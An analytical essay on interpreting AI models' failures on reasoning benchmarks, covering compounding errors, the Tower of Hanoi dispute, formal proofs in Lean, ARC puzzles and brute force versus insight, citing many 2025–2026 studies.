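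We also rarely know which abilities a question requires from a model. Fodor objects to the claim that FrontierMath requires deep insight, because problems that require insight from people may not require it from models. He also points to GPQA, a set of science questions. Models scored about the same on its hardest part as on the easier part, although the hardest part separated human experts from non-experts much more clearly. Fodor was warning against reading too much into high scores, but his point also applies to low ones. If our only reason to think a problem requires an abstraction is that people use one to solve it, we can't conclude from a model's failure that the model lacked that abstraction.

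### Compounding and small samples

In Burnham's simple picture of a problem as a chain of steps, a model that gets each of *n* steps right with probability *p* gets the whole solution right with probability *p*ⁿ, if its slips are independent. With 40 steps, going from 90% to 99% reliability matters even more than with ten:

0.90⁴⁰ ≈ 1.5%

0.99⁴⁰ ≈ 67%

Checking its work can help a model as much as making fewer slips. Suppose a model gets each step right 90% of the time, and can recognise a wrong step and try it once more. It then gets a step wrong only when both tries fail, which happens 1% of the time. Its success rate on a 40-step solution rises from 1.5% to 67%.

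If a model fails because of independent slips, its first mistake should come at different places in different attempts, and its success rate should fall predictably as solutions get longer. If each step is 90% reliable, the success rate is 35% for 10 steps, 12% for 20 and 1.5% for 40. But if the model lacks an idea needed for one step of a 40-step solution, and has no way around that step, it will always fail, however reliable the other 39 steps are.

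Fodor argues that models often fail on complex problems that have the same basic steps as simple ones, because they have learned superficial rules instead of the problem's structure. He accepts that people also fail on such problems through lapses of attention, but thinks that models fail for very different reasons. As with multiplication, lower accuracy on longer problems isn't enough to show this. Better evidence would be accuracy that falls faster than *p*ⁿ, or the same mistake repeated across attempts.

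Small tests add another uncertainty. If a model can solve a fraction *r* of all problems of some kind, its chance of scoring 0 out of 50 on a random selection is (1 − *r*)⁵⁰. This chance is 5% when

*r* = 1 − 0.05^(1/50) ≈ 5.8%

A score of zero on 50 problems is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 6%. (The upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of problems.) A model that gets each step right 90% of the time has a true success rate of 1.5% on 40-step problems, and it would score 0 out of 50 nearly half the time. If its successor scored 67%, a new ability might seem to have appeared suddenly.

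### The Tower of Hanoi and the river crossing

The best-known dispute over how to interpret failures began with *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), by Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple. They gave reasoning models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, four kinds of puzzle that could be made gradually larger. In the Tower of Hanoi, the solver must move a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, using a third peg as needed and never placing a disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for *n* disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves. In another puzzle, pairs of actors and agents must cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there too.

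Reasoning models did better than ordinary ones on medium-sized puzzles, but their accuracy fell to zero beyond a certain size. They also wrote less working as the puzzles approached that size, although they had plenty of tokens left. The researchers concluded that the models had fundamental limits and did not apply algorithms consistently.

A reply by Alex Lawsen, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), attributes some of the failures to the test. The models had to list every move, and a 15-disk tower takes 32,767. At roughly ten tokens a move, the list would need more than 300,000 tokens, but the models could write only 64,000. By the same estimate, even 13 disks would be too many. The models also got zero on some river puzzles that had no solution. A boat with three seats can't get six or more pairs across without breaking the rule.

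Lawsen also asked models for a short program that would print the moves for a 15-disk Tower of Hanoi, and reported high accuracy. So a model that can't list the moves may still know a general method for finding them. But such programs appear in many textbooks, and the models may have remembered one.

These corrections don't explain the models' trouble with smaller puzzles. Solving the Tower of Hanoi with eight disks takes 255 moves, or about 2,600 tokens, well within the limit. In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Dellibarda Varela and colleagues let models give their moves in stages, and the models still had trouble at around eight disks. The models did solve solvable river-crossing puzzles with more than 100 pairs, but the extra pairs add little difficulty, because a boat with four seats can take two pairs over, bring one pair back and repeat.

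Compounding errors explain much of what remains of the collapse. A model that gets 99% of its moves right would solve the five-disk puzzle 73% of the time, seven disks 28%, eight disks 8% and nine disks less than 1%. Its accuracy per move is the same at every size, even though a graph of these scores looks like a sudden loss of ability. Claude's first mistake on ten disks often came at around move 100, about where we would expect it with a 1% error rate. The fit isn't exact, because Claude was nearly perfect on five disks, so its error rate on short puzzles must have been below 1%.

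The Apple researchers then put the algorithm for the tower in the prompt, and the models failed at about the same size as before. The researchers took this as a further sign of weak reasoning. But it is also evidence that the models didn't fail because they lacked the idea, since giving them the algorithm should then have helped. The models had trouble carrying out a long procedure, whether or not they could have found it themselves.

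Better checking can solve that problem. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, which also used voting for multiplication, describes a system that completed the 20-disk tower, which takes 1,048,575 moves. A model working alone would need an error rate below one in 1.5 million per move to have an even chance of finishing without a mistake. The system instead generated one move at a time and chose each by vote. It also gave the model a strategy to follow, so the result shows reliable execution rather than an ability to find a method.

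Slips are a weaker explanation for the failures on the river crossing with three pairs. The puzzle can be solved in 11 moves, but Claude typically went wrong after about four, although it could make around 100 correct moves in the Tower of Hanoi. Shojaee and colleagues suggested that river puzzles with more than two pairs are rare on the web, so the models had seen few examples. If so, the models depended on familiar solutions, as the pattern-matching view predicts.

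### Less effort on harder problems

The drop in effort also survived the corrections, and a study published in July 2026 found the same thing on a different task. Petty, Hu and colleagues, in *RELIC*, gave models a made-up grammar and a string of symbols, and asked whether the grammar could produce the string. Here is a very small grammar:

S → A B, B → A C, A → 1, A → 2, C → 3

Starting from S, we replace each letter according to the rules until only symbols are left. This grammar can produce "1 2 3" but not "3 2 1". The real grammars had up to 500 rules of each kind, with several ways to replace the same letter, and the strings had up to 50 symbols. A program generated all of them at random, so the models could not have memorised the answers.

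The best of the eight models, OpenAI's o3, got 70.4% right, where guessing would give 50%. All the models did well only on small grammars and short strings. The work required by the standard method grows with the cube of the string's length, so a string twice as long takes about eight times as much work. But the number of tokens the models wrote peaked early, at about a tenth of the limit, and then fell.

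For the GPT-4.1 models, whose working was visible, the researchers had GPT-5 sort the responses into those that applied the rules and those that guessed. The models switched to guessing at about the same string length at which they began to write less, a change Petty and colleagues call "quiet quitting". In one response, the model rejected a string for lacking a symbol that was not in the grammar. OpenAI hides the working of o3 and o4-mini, so the researchers inferred their guessing from the falling token counts. That seems reasonable, because a model still following the method would have needed more tokens for longer strings.

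The researchers' suggestion that these models would have succeeded if they had kept going is less certain, because some attempts that did apply the rules failed as errors accumulated. When a long attempt will probably go wrong anyway, giving up early may reduce accuracy only slightly. We could separate the effect of giving up early from that of unreliable steps by making the model fill in the standard method's table one cell at a time. Petty and colleagues leave guidance about strategy to future work. They trained two small Gemma models on examples and found no clear improvement, but the examples contained only yes-or-no answers and did not demonstrate the method.

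The study's scores are outdated because its OpenAI models date from May 2025 or earlier. Its method is still useful because anyone who knows how much work a task requires can compare that with the number of tokens a model uses, even when the company hides the model's reasoning.

### One model, two scores

In early 2025, OpenAI reported that o3-mini solved over 32% of FrontierMath problems on its first attempt when it could run Python code, while Epoch AI ran its own test of the model and got 11%. On a test with a few hundred problems, that gap is too large to be due to chance.

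*Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* quotes Epoch's possible explanations for the difference between its results and OpenAI's. OpenAI might have used better software around the model or more computing time, and Epoch had tested the full set of problems. The two organisations also disagreed about which problems were hard for o3-mini. OpenAI reported more than 28% on the hardest tier, almost as high as the model's overall score, whereas Epoch found that o3-mini did much better on the easiest tier than on the other two.

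That essay's author had doubted that more computing time would help much, but he added a correction after publishing it. Elliot Glazer, Epoch's lead mathematician, had told him that OpenAI let the model reason for far longer than ordinary users could, and that the model was often good at using the extra time to catch its own mistakes. This suggests that the lower score was partly due to too little computing time. But outsiders couldn't repeat OpenAI's test with only the time limit changed, so they couldn't tell how much of the gap came from computing time.

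The essay also describes a faulty question, the first of FrontierMath's public sample problems, which made no sense as stated because it contained a wrong formula. The problem had been online for four months when the essay's author found the mistake, and apparently nobody had reported it. The mathematician who wrote the problem agreed that the formula was wrong but thought models had understood what he meant, because he had heard that some of their approaches gave roughly the right answer. A program that checks for an exact answer would still give those answers zero.

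### Category theory in Lean

Category theory studies mathematical structures mostly through the maps between them rather than through what they contain. It is among the most abstract parts of mathematics, so it seems a good place to look for abstractions that models lack. For *LeanCat*, Xu, Dai and colleagues (2025) collected 100 statements from the subject for models to prove in Lean. The best model, Claude Opus 4.5, proved 8.25% with one attempt at each and 12% with four. With four attempts, it proved half of the 20 easy problems and none of the 38 hard ones. The researchers called the results a "stark abstraction gap".

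The score of zero on the hard problems is partly a result of how the problems were labeled. Half of each difficulty rating came from human judgment, and half from whether a group of models, including several that the researchers later tested, had already solved the problem. A problem that any of these models had solved could count as hard only if people rated it at least 9 out of 10. With 38 problems, a score of zero is also compatible with a true success rate of up to about 8%.

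Xu and colleagues found that the most common cause of failed attempts was a lack of knowledge about Mathlib. Models couldn't recall the right theorems or made up names for them. Other failures fit a missing abstraction better. For example, a model would argue about the elements inside a structure when the proof had to work with the maps between structures. Some models also proved a few intermediate facts but couldn't connect them.

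Rongge (2026) announced the benchmark in the Lean forum thread *LeanCat benchmark (category theory in Lean 4)*. Jason Rute replied that the tests of existing models were "very weak" because they allowed only one to four attempts, which is rare in this field. He also pointed out that the first problem was already a theorem in Mathlib. Joël Riou noticed that problem 76 asked for a one-to-one matching between two categories when it should have asked for an equivalence, which also has to respect the maps.

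One of the benchmark's creators said in the thread that some of the proofs took more than 1,000 lines of Lean. A model that got 99.9% of its lines right would write 1,000 lines without a mistake only 37% of the time. In the main test, the models also had to write each proof without seeing Lean's error messages, so they couldn't correct their mistakes.

When models could search Mathlib and revise their proofs after Lean had checked them, the best score doubled from 12 problems to 24. The 24 included one of the hard problems, which by then numbered 40. In the summary of their paper for ICML 2026, a machine learning conference, Xu and colleagues no longer mention an abstraction gap. They write instead that "formal grounding, retrieval, and interaction change measured performance".

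The same model can do much better still. In *A Minimal Agent for Automated Theorem Proving*, Requena, Letson and colleagues (2026) let Claude Opus 4.5 revise each proof up to 50 times, keep notes on what had gone wrong, and search Mathlib and the web. It proved 59% of the LeanCat problems. The researchers did no extra training, so most of the original failures can't have been due to a lasting limit on the model's ability.

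Web searches complicate this a little, because many of the problems come from textbooks and the model may have found the main idea of some proofs online. But search probably wasn't the main reason for the improvement. In a separate experiment on 100 problems from the Putnam, a university mathematics contest, Requena and colleagues added the parts of their system one by one. Feedback from Lean helped most, followed by notes on earlier attempts, and search helped least. We would expect this order if many of the failures came from slips that the model could fix with feedback.

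The Putnam experiment also shows how a technical detail can distort a comparison of models' mathematical ability. Claude models proved about three times as many theorems as Gemini models. But 56% of the errors by Gemini 3 Flash and 33% of those by Gemini 3 Pro came from loading library files incorrectly, often because the model was using an older version of Lean. For the two Claude models, the figures were 1.1% and 0.4%.

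*Can Opus 4.6 do Category Theory in Lean?* describes an informal trial in which Claude Opus 4.6, with a programmer's help and constant feedback from Lean, built a category theory library of about 900 lines in two half-hour sessions. The model had trouble planning long chains of rewriting, and giving it more time to think didn't obviously help. The programmer thought people were still clearly better at deciding which parts of a proof should be named separately. But the library followed standard textbooks, so the trial mostly tested whether the model could express known ideas in Lean.

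### Correct proofs that Lean rejected

The table's test for an awkward format is to grade the argument separately, and researchers have done this for algebra. *FATE* (Jiang, He and colleagues, 2025) introduced two sets of 100 problems: FATE-H, at the level of graduate courses, and FATE-X, at the level of PhD qualifying exams or above. With 64 attempts at each problem, the best models proved only 3% of FATE-H in Lean and none of FATE-X.

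Most of the models they tested wrote an ordinary mathematical proof before translating it into Lean. Experts graded these first proofs from four models, using a single attempt at each problem. The scores for DeepSeek-R1 were very different from its results in Lean:

| | FATE-H | FATE-X |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, ordinary proof, one attempt | 71% | 33% |
| DeepSeek-R1, Lean proof, 64 attempts | 0% | 0% |
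| PhD students and postdocs, ordinary proof | 73% | 21% |

The people in the last row specialised in algebra and had two and a half hours for five problems. DeepSeek-R1 scored about the same as them on FATE-H and higher on FATE-X, but anyone who saw only its Lean scores would have thought it couldn't do graduate algebra at all.

Jiang and colleagues examined the errors in the Lean translations of DeepSeek-R1's 71 correct proofs of FATE-H problems. In 70 translations, the model used theorems that don't exist in Mathlib or misused ones that do. The same number had errors in Lean's syntax or types, and 63 changed the opening lines of the file, which the model was supposed to leave alone. All 71 followed the original proof's argument. So on these problems, the model had a correct argument but failed in Lean because it lacked knowledge of the library and familiarity with the format.

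*LongCat-Flash-Prover* (2026) reports that general reasoning models did much worse than specialised ones at formal proof, and suggests that this skill doesn't readily emerge from general reasoning or coding ability. But the gap depends heavily on the conditions. With feedback from Lean, the general-purpose Claude Opus 4.5 proved 66% of FATE-H and 24% of FATE-X in a single run, far more than the specialised models that worked without feedback. A more elaborate specialised system, Seed-Prover 1.5, proved 80% and 33%. *LongCat-Flash-Prover* also warns that some official Lean statements in standard benchmarks may not match the intended problems, which could make a proof impossible.

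A missing abstraction could still explain some of the failures on FATE-X. In 38% of its problems, the statement depends on definitions that Mathlib doesn't contain, so the solver has to prove basic facts about them first. Jiang and colleagues found that models rarely wrote supporting lemmas (smaller results that help prove the main one) for these problems. Deciding which lemmas would be useful is close to forming an abstraction, and more practice with Lean's syntax wouldn't necessarily help with it. But a model might also leave out a lemma because it doesn't know how to write one in Lean. A tester could distinguish these two causes by giving the model statements of the useful lemmas without their proofs. A model that had only failed to think of the lemmas should then finish the proof, while one that was bad at writing Lean would probably still get stuck.

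## Tests of whether a model can find a new approach or form a new concept

A model that finishes a proof after being given a hint can use the idea in the hint, but it might not be able to come up with such an idea itself. To test whether it can, researchers need problems on which the model's usual method fails. The results are most informative if the idea that solves the problem was not in the training data and if people took the same test. Most experiments meet only one of these two conditions, or neither.

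### Practising one method and needing another

Margaret Boden, a cognitive scientist, distinguished three kinds of creativity. People can explore the possibilities that existing rules allow, combine familiar ideas in unfamiliar ways, or change the rules so that they can think of things they could not think of before.

Sun, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *OMEGA*, based three tests of mathematical problem-solving on Boden's work. A program generated problems from 40 templates, roughly at the level of the AIME contest, and each template called for one method. The researchers trained a model on one set of problems by reinforcement learning, then tested it on a related set:

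- In the exploratory test, the new problems are harder versions of the old ones. A model might practise counting the rectangles in an octagon and then have to count those in a 12-sided figure.
- In the compositional test, the model practises two skills separately and then needs both. It might practise finding common factors of whole numbers and finding the roots of polynomials, and then have to find the greatest common divisor of two polynomials.
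- In the transformative test, the new problems resemble the old ones, but the practised method fails or becomes unmanageable.

One transformative pair is about counting words, where any string of letters counts as a word. The practice problem asks how many five-letter words we can make from three c's, two a's and two t's. Splitting this into cases by the number of c's gives 40 words with three c's, 60 with two and 30 with one, for a total of 130. The test problem asks how many words of length n we can make from n − 1 copies each of a, b and c. The number of cases now grows with n, so it is much easier to count all 3ⁿ strings of the three letters and subtract the ones we can't make. Those are the three strings that repeat a single letter n times, so the answer is 3ⁿ − 3.

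Even here, a correct answer doesn't prove that the model found the argument, because it could guess the formula from the counts for n = 2, 3 and 4, which are 6, 24 and 78. Deep Think guessed a formula this way on a FrontierMath practice problem.

In another pair, the practised method is useless rather than slow. The model practises solving equations by testing a short list of possible fractions, then has to solve x⁵ + 10x³ + 20x − 4 = 0. The only candidates are 1, 2 and 4 and their negatives, and none of them works. But substituting x = t − 2/t turns the equation into

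t⁵ − 32/t⁵ = 4,

which is a quadratic equation in t⁵ with solutions 8 and −4. Both lead to the same real root, the fifth root of 8 minus the fifth root of 4, or about 0.196.

Sun and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a model with 7 billion parameters, on 1,000 problems at a time. In the exploratory test, training often helped. On logic puzzles, accuracy started at 30% and rose by 61 percentage points at the practised difficulty and 53 points on harder puzzles. In geometry, the gains were 31 and 8 points. But on the hardest common-factor problems, accuracy stayed at 3% even after the model had practised all the easier levels.

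Gains were smaller on problems that needed two skills together. Practice raised accuracy on one geometry skill by nearly 70 points, from a starting level of 13%, but accuracy on the combined problems mostly rose by only a few points. The largest gain for any pair of skills was 15 points.

In the transformative test, accuracy often stayed at 0%. In one case it rose by 10 points, but the model was still using the old method, which happened to work on some variants. Training on finding the rank of a matrix (the number of independent rows) raised accuracy on that kind of problem by 56 points, but lowered it on transformative problems from 70% to 40%.

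The fall from 70% shows that the model could solve many of those problems before it practised. The ideas it needed were probably not new to it either. Counting everything and subtracting the exceptions is a standard technique, and the researchers excluded it only from the practice problems, not from the much larger body of text the model had learned from earlier. The transformative test therefore measures whether a model will give up a method it has just practised and choose a better one, which is less than Boden's third kind of creativity requires.

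Sun and colleagues contrast these results with how mathematicians combine skills, but their example is Grigori Perelman's proof of the Poincaré conjecture rather than a test of people. A student who had just solved 1,000 problems by one method might also keep using it on the next one.

The researchers also tested four stronger models, including DeepSeek-R1 and o4-mini, on increasingly difficult problems, and accuracy fell towards zero. On larger matrices, calculation made up less of DeepSeek-R1's working (below 40%, down from 65%) and guesses made up more, although its calculations were more often right. This resembles the "quiet quitting" that Petty and colleagues found. But the training experiments used only small models, so the near-zero transformative scores are weak evidence about today's best models.

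### Arithmetic without zero

To be sure that an idea is new to a model, researchers have to control all of its training data. Zeng, Griffiths and Lake (2026), in *Nothing from Something*, tried this with the number zero. They trained networks on 10,000 sums such as 2 − 1 + 4 + 5 = 10. No training problem contained a zero to the left of the equals sign, and none had zero as its answer. The symbol "0" did appear in training, at the end of answers such as 10 and 20. The test problems included 3 − 3 and 2 + 6 + 0.

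The main networks were the size of GPT-2, a language model from 2019 with 124 million parameters. Some learned arithmetic from scratch, while others first learned English from web text. The researchers removed texts with mathematical symbols and changed most numerals into words so that the English training would not teach arithmetic.

None of the networks learned to handle zero unaided, but they learned quickly once their training included some examples of it. With 64 examples, the network that had learned English first solved more than 60% of the test problems, and with 1,024 it solved more than 90%. On average, it needed 48.5% fewer examples than a network without English to reach the same accuracy.

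The researchers then left out each of the other digits in turn. Without examples, the networks handled digits in the middle, such as four and five, more easily, and zero and nine were the hardest. When they repeated the experiment in base 8, zero and seven were the hardest. The researchers suggest that a network can fill a gap between familiar digits more easily than it can go beyond them. If so, the networks may have had trouble with zero partly because it is at the end of the range, not only because "nothing" is a difficult idea.

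The training problems may even have taught the networks not to answer "0". None of the answers in the 10,000 examples began with that symbol, and training lowers the probability of a token that never comes next. This could explain failures on problems like 3 − 3, but not on problems like 2 + 6 + 0, whose answer is 8.

The English text was not completely free of zero either. Dates and times kept their numerals, and the researchers removed symbols but not number words, so the word "zero" could remain. Knowing words like "zero" and "nothing" may have helped the network learn from fewer examples. But the comparison network had learned nothing before arithmetic, so perhaps any earlier training on orderly data would have helped. Zeng and colleagues leave open what the network transferred from English.

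Experiments on a model of this size can show that training on arithmetic doesn't automatically produce a concept of zero, even when some of the examples hint at it, but they can't show that a large reasoning model would fail in the same way. The networks had to answer immediately, without written working. And in Yang and colleagues' study of nonsense words, the GPT-2 models were the only ones without robust evidence of the heads that mark abstract roles.

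Zeng and colleagues also tested two models with a billion parameters, using new symbols for the digits because the models had already been trained on text about zero. Both failed. But they too learned the new symbols by gradual training, whereas a reasoning model could work out what an unfamiliar symbol means by comparing the examples in its prompt. However, any model capable of this has almost certainly been trained on text about zero, so a new symbol for zero would test only whether it recognises a number it has already learned.

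A fair comparison with people is just as hard, since few adults have never heard of zero. History suggests that the idea is not obvious. According to Zeng and colleagues, the Babylonians used a mark for an empty place in a number about 2,400 years before the Indian mathematician Brahmagupta defined zero as a number in 628. Most people who did arithmetic in those centuries would also have failed to discover zero unaided.

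### New rules in grid puzzles and games

Each of Chollet's ARC puzzles shows only a few pairs of coloured grids, before and after some change, and the solver has to find the rule behind the change and apply it to another grid. In one puzzle, the rule is to remove the top and bottom shapes. The grids have at most 30 rows and 30 columns and use ten colours.

The best program in the 2024 ARC contest got about 54% on the hidden puzzles. Scores on ARC-AGI-2, a later and harder set, rose faster than many people expected. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the winning score on its hidden puzzles rose from 24.03% in 2025 to 91.25% in December 2026, and that four teams passed 85%. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system that scored 87.22% on the public leaderboard. Several copies of a language model independently write programs that turn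 the "before" grids into the "after" grids and test them on the examples. Another copy then inspects and revises their answers. So the system searches over rules rather than answers, proposing rules and discarding the ones that don't fit.

ARC-AGI-3 replaces the puzzles with small games that have no instructions. The player has to discover the controls, the rules and the goal by trying things. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that the model scored 62.7% when it could carry forward only the notes it saved, and 99.9% when the software preserved the model's reasoning from one request to the next and condensed long histories.

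The same kind of change had already helped an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, as OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes. The official software had discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. With the change, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, according to MINT Research's *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026).

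Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, credits the higher score to the software around the model. The software clearly mattered, but preserving the model's reasoning didn't give it the rules of any game, so GPT-6 Astra still had to work those out. People who play the games also remember their reasoning from one move to the next. The lower score measures how well the model copes with losing most of its memory, which is a different ability from forming a rule.

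ARC Prize found that GPT-6 Astra wrote logical rules describing how unfamiliar games worked and developed its own shorthand to track the game and plan moves. The model used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. That figure is less certain because ARC Prize later revised five of its launch-day metrics.

This is good evidence that a model can form an abstraction that is new to it, because the particular rules were unfamiliar, people took the same test, and a description of a game's rules leaves out the details that don't matter. In 2024, Chollet thought that a language model without search could only fill in templates it already had, and this result goes beyond that. But the designers built the games from basic ideas that people and models already have, such as objects. The solver has to combine these ideas into a new description, but doesn't need a concept that couldn't be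 expressed in terms of them.

### Right answers from unintended rules

A model can also solve a grid puzzle with a rule the puzzle's designer didn't intend. Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Models Perform Human-like Abstract Reasoning Across Modalities?*, looked for such rules in models' answers to ConceptARC, a set of 480 easy ARC problems based on 16 concepts, such as "inside and outside" or "top and bottom". They asked models for a rule as well as a grid, then judged whether each rule fitted the examples and, if it did, whether it used the intended concept.

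In one problem, the solver has to extract a shape from a patterned background, and a person described the rule that way. OpenAI's o3 instead looked for the one colour missing from both the first row and the first column, then cut out the smallest rectangle containing all of that colour. This rule works on the three examples but would fail if the shape reached the first row.

The table compares o3, which received the grids as numbers and could run Python code, with people from an earlier study, who saw coloured pictures.

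| Result | o3 | People |
|---|---|---|
| Right grid, intended rule | 54.8% | 53% |
| Right grid, rule fits the examples but is not the intended one | 15.6% | 3% |
| Right grid, wrong rule | 5.2% | 3% |
| Right grid, rule missing or unclear | 0% | 14% |
| Wrong grid | 24.4% | 27% |

About 28% of o3's correct answers came with an unintended or wrong rule, compared with 8% of people's, or 10% if we leave out the missing and unclear rules. Beger and colleagues conclude that accuracy alone can make a model look better at abstract reasoning than it is.

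The table also shows that o3 gave both the right grid and the intended rule about as often as people are known to have done. People's true share could be as high as 67%, because some of their rules are missing. So o3 may have been worse at finding the intended concept, but much of the difference between the 28% and the 8% comes from puzzles that o3 solved in another way.

The text format probably encouraged some of the odd rules, because it represented each colour as a number. A model could use the fact that 3 is greater than 2, which a picture doesn't show. When the models received pictures, the best accuracy was only 29.2%, but this understates how often they found the intended rule. In 27% of the cases where o3 drew the wrong grid, it had stated the rule correctly.

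There is also no logical reason to prefer the intended rule when another fits every example, just as the same sums can fit both addition and "quus". People tend to agree with the puzzle's designer because both see the grids as pictures of objects. A model that receives the grids as rows of numbers may reasonably find a different rule. The difference would still matter in practice, because a rule about objects is more likely to work on the next grid.

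We also can't be sure that the models used the rules they stated. Claude, for example, described the schoolbook method of addition while computing the answer in another way. Beger and colleagues found that o3's rules mostly matched the grids it produced, which makes those rules more credible, but they didn't look inside the model. The concepts were not new, and the puzzles had been public since 2023, so the study is about which familiar abstraction a model chooses.

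### One rule on ten grids

An unintended rule should work on some new grids and fail on others, so researchers can detect one without asking the model to explain itself. In *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) wrote a program that generates new puzzles for the same 16 concepts. Their dataset, CONCEPTARC-100, has 100 puzzles per concept, each with three examples and ten test grids. They tested only models whose weights anyone can download.

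The best of these, Qwen3.5-27B, got 63.5% of the grids right. It solved at least one grid in 93% of the puzzles but all ten in only 23%. If every grid had the same 63.5% chance of being solved, the model would have solved all ten in about 1% of the puzzles. So it had largely mastered some rules, but on about 70% of the puzzles it got some grids right and others wrong.

These mixed results could come from unintended rules or from occasional mistakes in applying the right rule. A model that knows the rule but makes a mistake on one grid in twenty would solve all ten only about 60% of the time. To distinguish the two explanations, researchers could check whether the failures occur on grids where a likely shortcut gives a different answer from the intended rule. Programs generate the puzzles, so researchers could make as many of these grids as they needed.

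Difficulty also varied by concept. Qwen3.5-27B got 83% of the grids right for "center" and 73% for "above and below", but 40% for "order", 36% for "same and different" and 33% for "count". The last three require comparing or counting objects, whereas the first two depend on position, which is easier to read from the rows and columns.

Too few examples can produce a similar pattern. Mondorf and colleagues trained a network with only 18 million parameters on the three examples of each puzzle, and it solved all ten grids in 2% of the puzzles. With 24 examples per puzzle, it did so in 58%, well above any of the large models. This suggests that a network can learn many of these rules properly when the examples rule out the alternatives. It is not evidence that the small network was better at abstraction than the large models, because it had eight times as many examples.

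To examine how the models represent the puzzles, the researchers also recorded each model's internal activity just after it had read the third example, and averaged this over eight sets of examples for each puzzle. They then measured how often the averages for two puzzles with the same label were closer together than those for two puzzles with different labels, where chance would give 50%. The labels, taken from the programs that generated the puzzles, described the layout of the grid, how the objects to change were chosen, the operation applied to them, and the concept.

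In the early layers of Qwen3.5-27B, puzzles with similar layouts had the closest representations. In the later layers, the operation, such as recolouring or moving, mattered most. At the peak, puzzles that shared an operation were closer 73.4% of the time, compared with 64.5% for puzzles that shared a concept. Visual similarity explains only part of this. When the researchers compared only puzzles that looked alike, the figure for operations was still 71.6%.

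So the model does group puzzles by something general, the operation needed to solve them, rather than by the headings people gave them. This isn't necessarily a weakness. "Recolour the objects inside the box" and "remove the squares between the lines" both involve containment, but a solver who is about to draw the answer needs to know whether to recolour or remove. An operation that applies to many shapes and layouts also meets the usual definition of an abstraction.

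The evidence is only correlational, because the researchers did not change these representations to see whether the answers changed. The puzzles were new but used existing concepts and operations. An independent annotator identified the intended concept in 97% of them. This shows that people can recognise the concepts, but it does not measure how often they would get all ten grids right.

### Insight or brute force

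Brainteasers often have a slow solution and a short one that depends on noticing something. *Creativity or Brute Force?* (Han, Dai and colleagues, 2025) examined how models solved 242 mathematical and 236 logical puzzles from the website Braingle.

In one puzzle, the solver has to find a six-digit number from several clues. One very long clue involves the sum of six rearrangements of the number, such as the number with its first digit moved to the end. The first and last digits of this sum match the last two digits of the number, in some order. In another clue, the digits of the number add up to the two-digit number formed by its last two digits.

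The short solution starts from the fact that the six rearrangements put every digit in every position exactly once, so their total is 111,111 times the sum of the digits. For 416,723, the digits add up to 23, and 111,111 × 23 = 2,555,553. If the number's last two digits are X and Y, the total begins with X and ends with Y as long as X + Y is less than 10, because then nothing carries into the first digit. So, given the other clue, the complicated instruction means only that the last two digits add up to less than 10.

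OpenAI's o3 left this clue until last, then wrote out all six numbers and added them. Han and colleagues suggest that o3 judged the clue by its length and so did not identify its usefulness.

To measure how common this is, the researchers had o3 classify solutions as brute force or not, using examples they had labelled. All the models solved a sizable share of the puzzles without brute force, but all of them also used it on some puzzles where the published human solution did not. Stronger models used brute force less, and so did models told to reason rigorously and avoid guesswork. The effect of these instructions suggests that brute force is partly a habit, since a model that changes its approach when asked must have had another one available.

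Some of the brute force seems to come from a missing idea. The models used it more often on puzzles whose human solution they couldn't summarise accurately. Hints helped a little. DeepSeek-R1's accuracy rose from 66.8% to 72.4% on the mathematical puzzles and from 44.6% to 49.4% on the logical ones. The gain on the mathematical puzzles is about 14 puzzles, or a sixth of those it had failed. If the hints contained the crucial ideas, most of its failures had other causes, but some hints may have been too vague to help.

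Braingle publishes its answers online, so the models may have been trained on many of these puzzles and their solutions. The researchers compared the models with published solutions instead of testing people, and those solutions are probably neater than most people's first attempts.

A solver may also have good reasons to prefer brute force. Aenugu (2026), in *Mathematics for and by Human Cognition*, suggests that people invent abstractions when their existing methods become too expensive. In simplified form, looking for a new abstraction is worthwhile if

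(expected cost of finding it) + (expected cost of solving the problem with it) < (expected cost of carrying on without it).

On the 4×4 chessboard with missing corners, checking three cases takes less effort than thinking to use the colours of the squares. On a 20×20 board, almost any time spent looking for a better idea would be worthwhile. Looking for one becomes worthwhile sooner for people than for a model that calculates quickly and doesn't get bored, because people can hold only a few things in mind and find long calculations tedious. John Napier complained about that tedium when he introduced logarithms.

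Aenugu considers it an open question whether language models can form novel abstractions rather than new combinations of existing ones. The theory suggests investigating this by making brute force require more computation. Models should then look for insights more often if they had been using brute force because it took little computation, but they should just fail if they lack the insights. Han and colleagues changed the instructions and the hints but not the amount of computation brute force required, so their study can't distinguish between these explanations.

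## Known techniques or new theory in AI solutions to open problems

A problem that mathematicians have failed to solve for decades may require a new concept, or only known methods that nobody has combined. Epoch AI wrote in July 2026 that even the most impressive AI results so far had applied known techniques, and that developing new theory to solve a problem would be a significant step forward. In Epoch's view, nobody can tell beforehand which problems need new theory, so we have to analyse the solutions afterwards.

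There are now many AI solutions to open problems. One, found with Anthropic's model Fable, is a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which is about when polynomial maps can be undone. Terence Tao noted in July that the counterexample takes very little time to check, but that a brute-force search would have been highly unlikely to find it. In October OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, which is about how sharply waves can focus. Three other results show more clearly what methods the proofs use.

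### Unit distances

Paul Erdős asked in 1946 how many pairs among *n* points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. He conjectured that the number can't exceed *n*^(1+o(1)), where o(1) shrinks to zero as *n* grows. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved this by constructing sets of points with at least *n*^(1+ε) such pairs, for a fixed ε above zero. *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) gives a shorter version of the proof, with comments from each of the nine mathematicians who wrote the paper.

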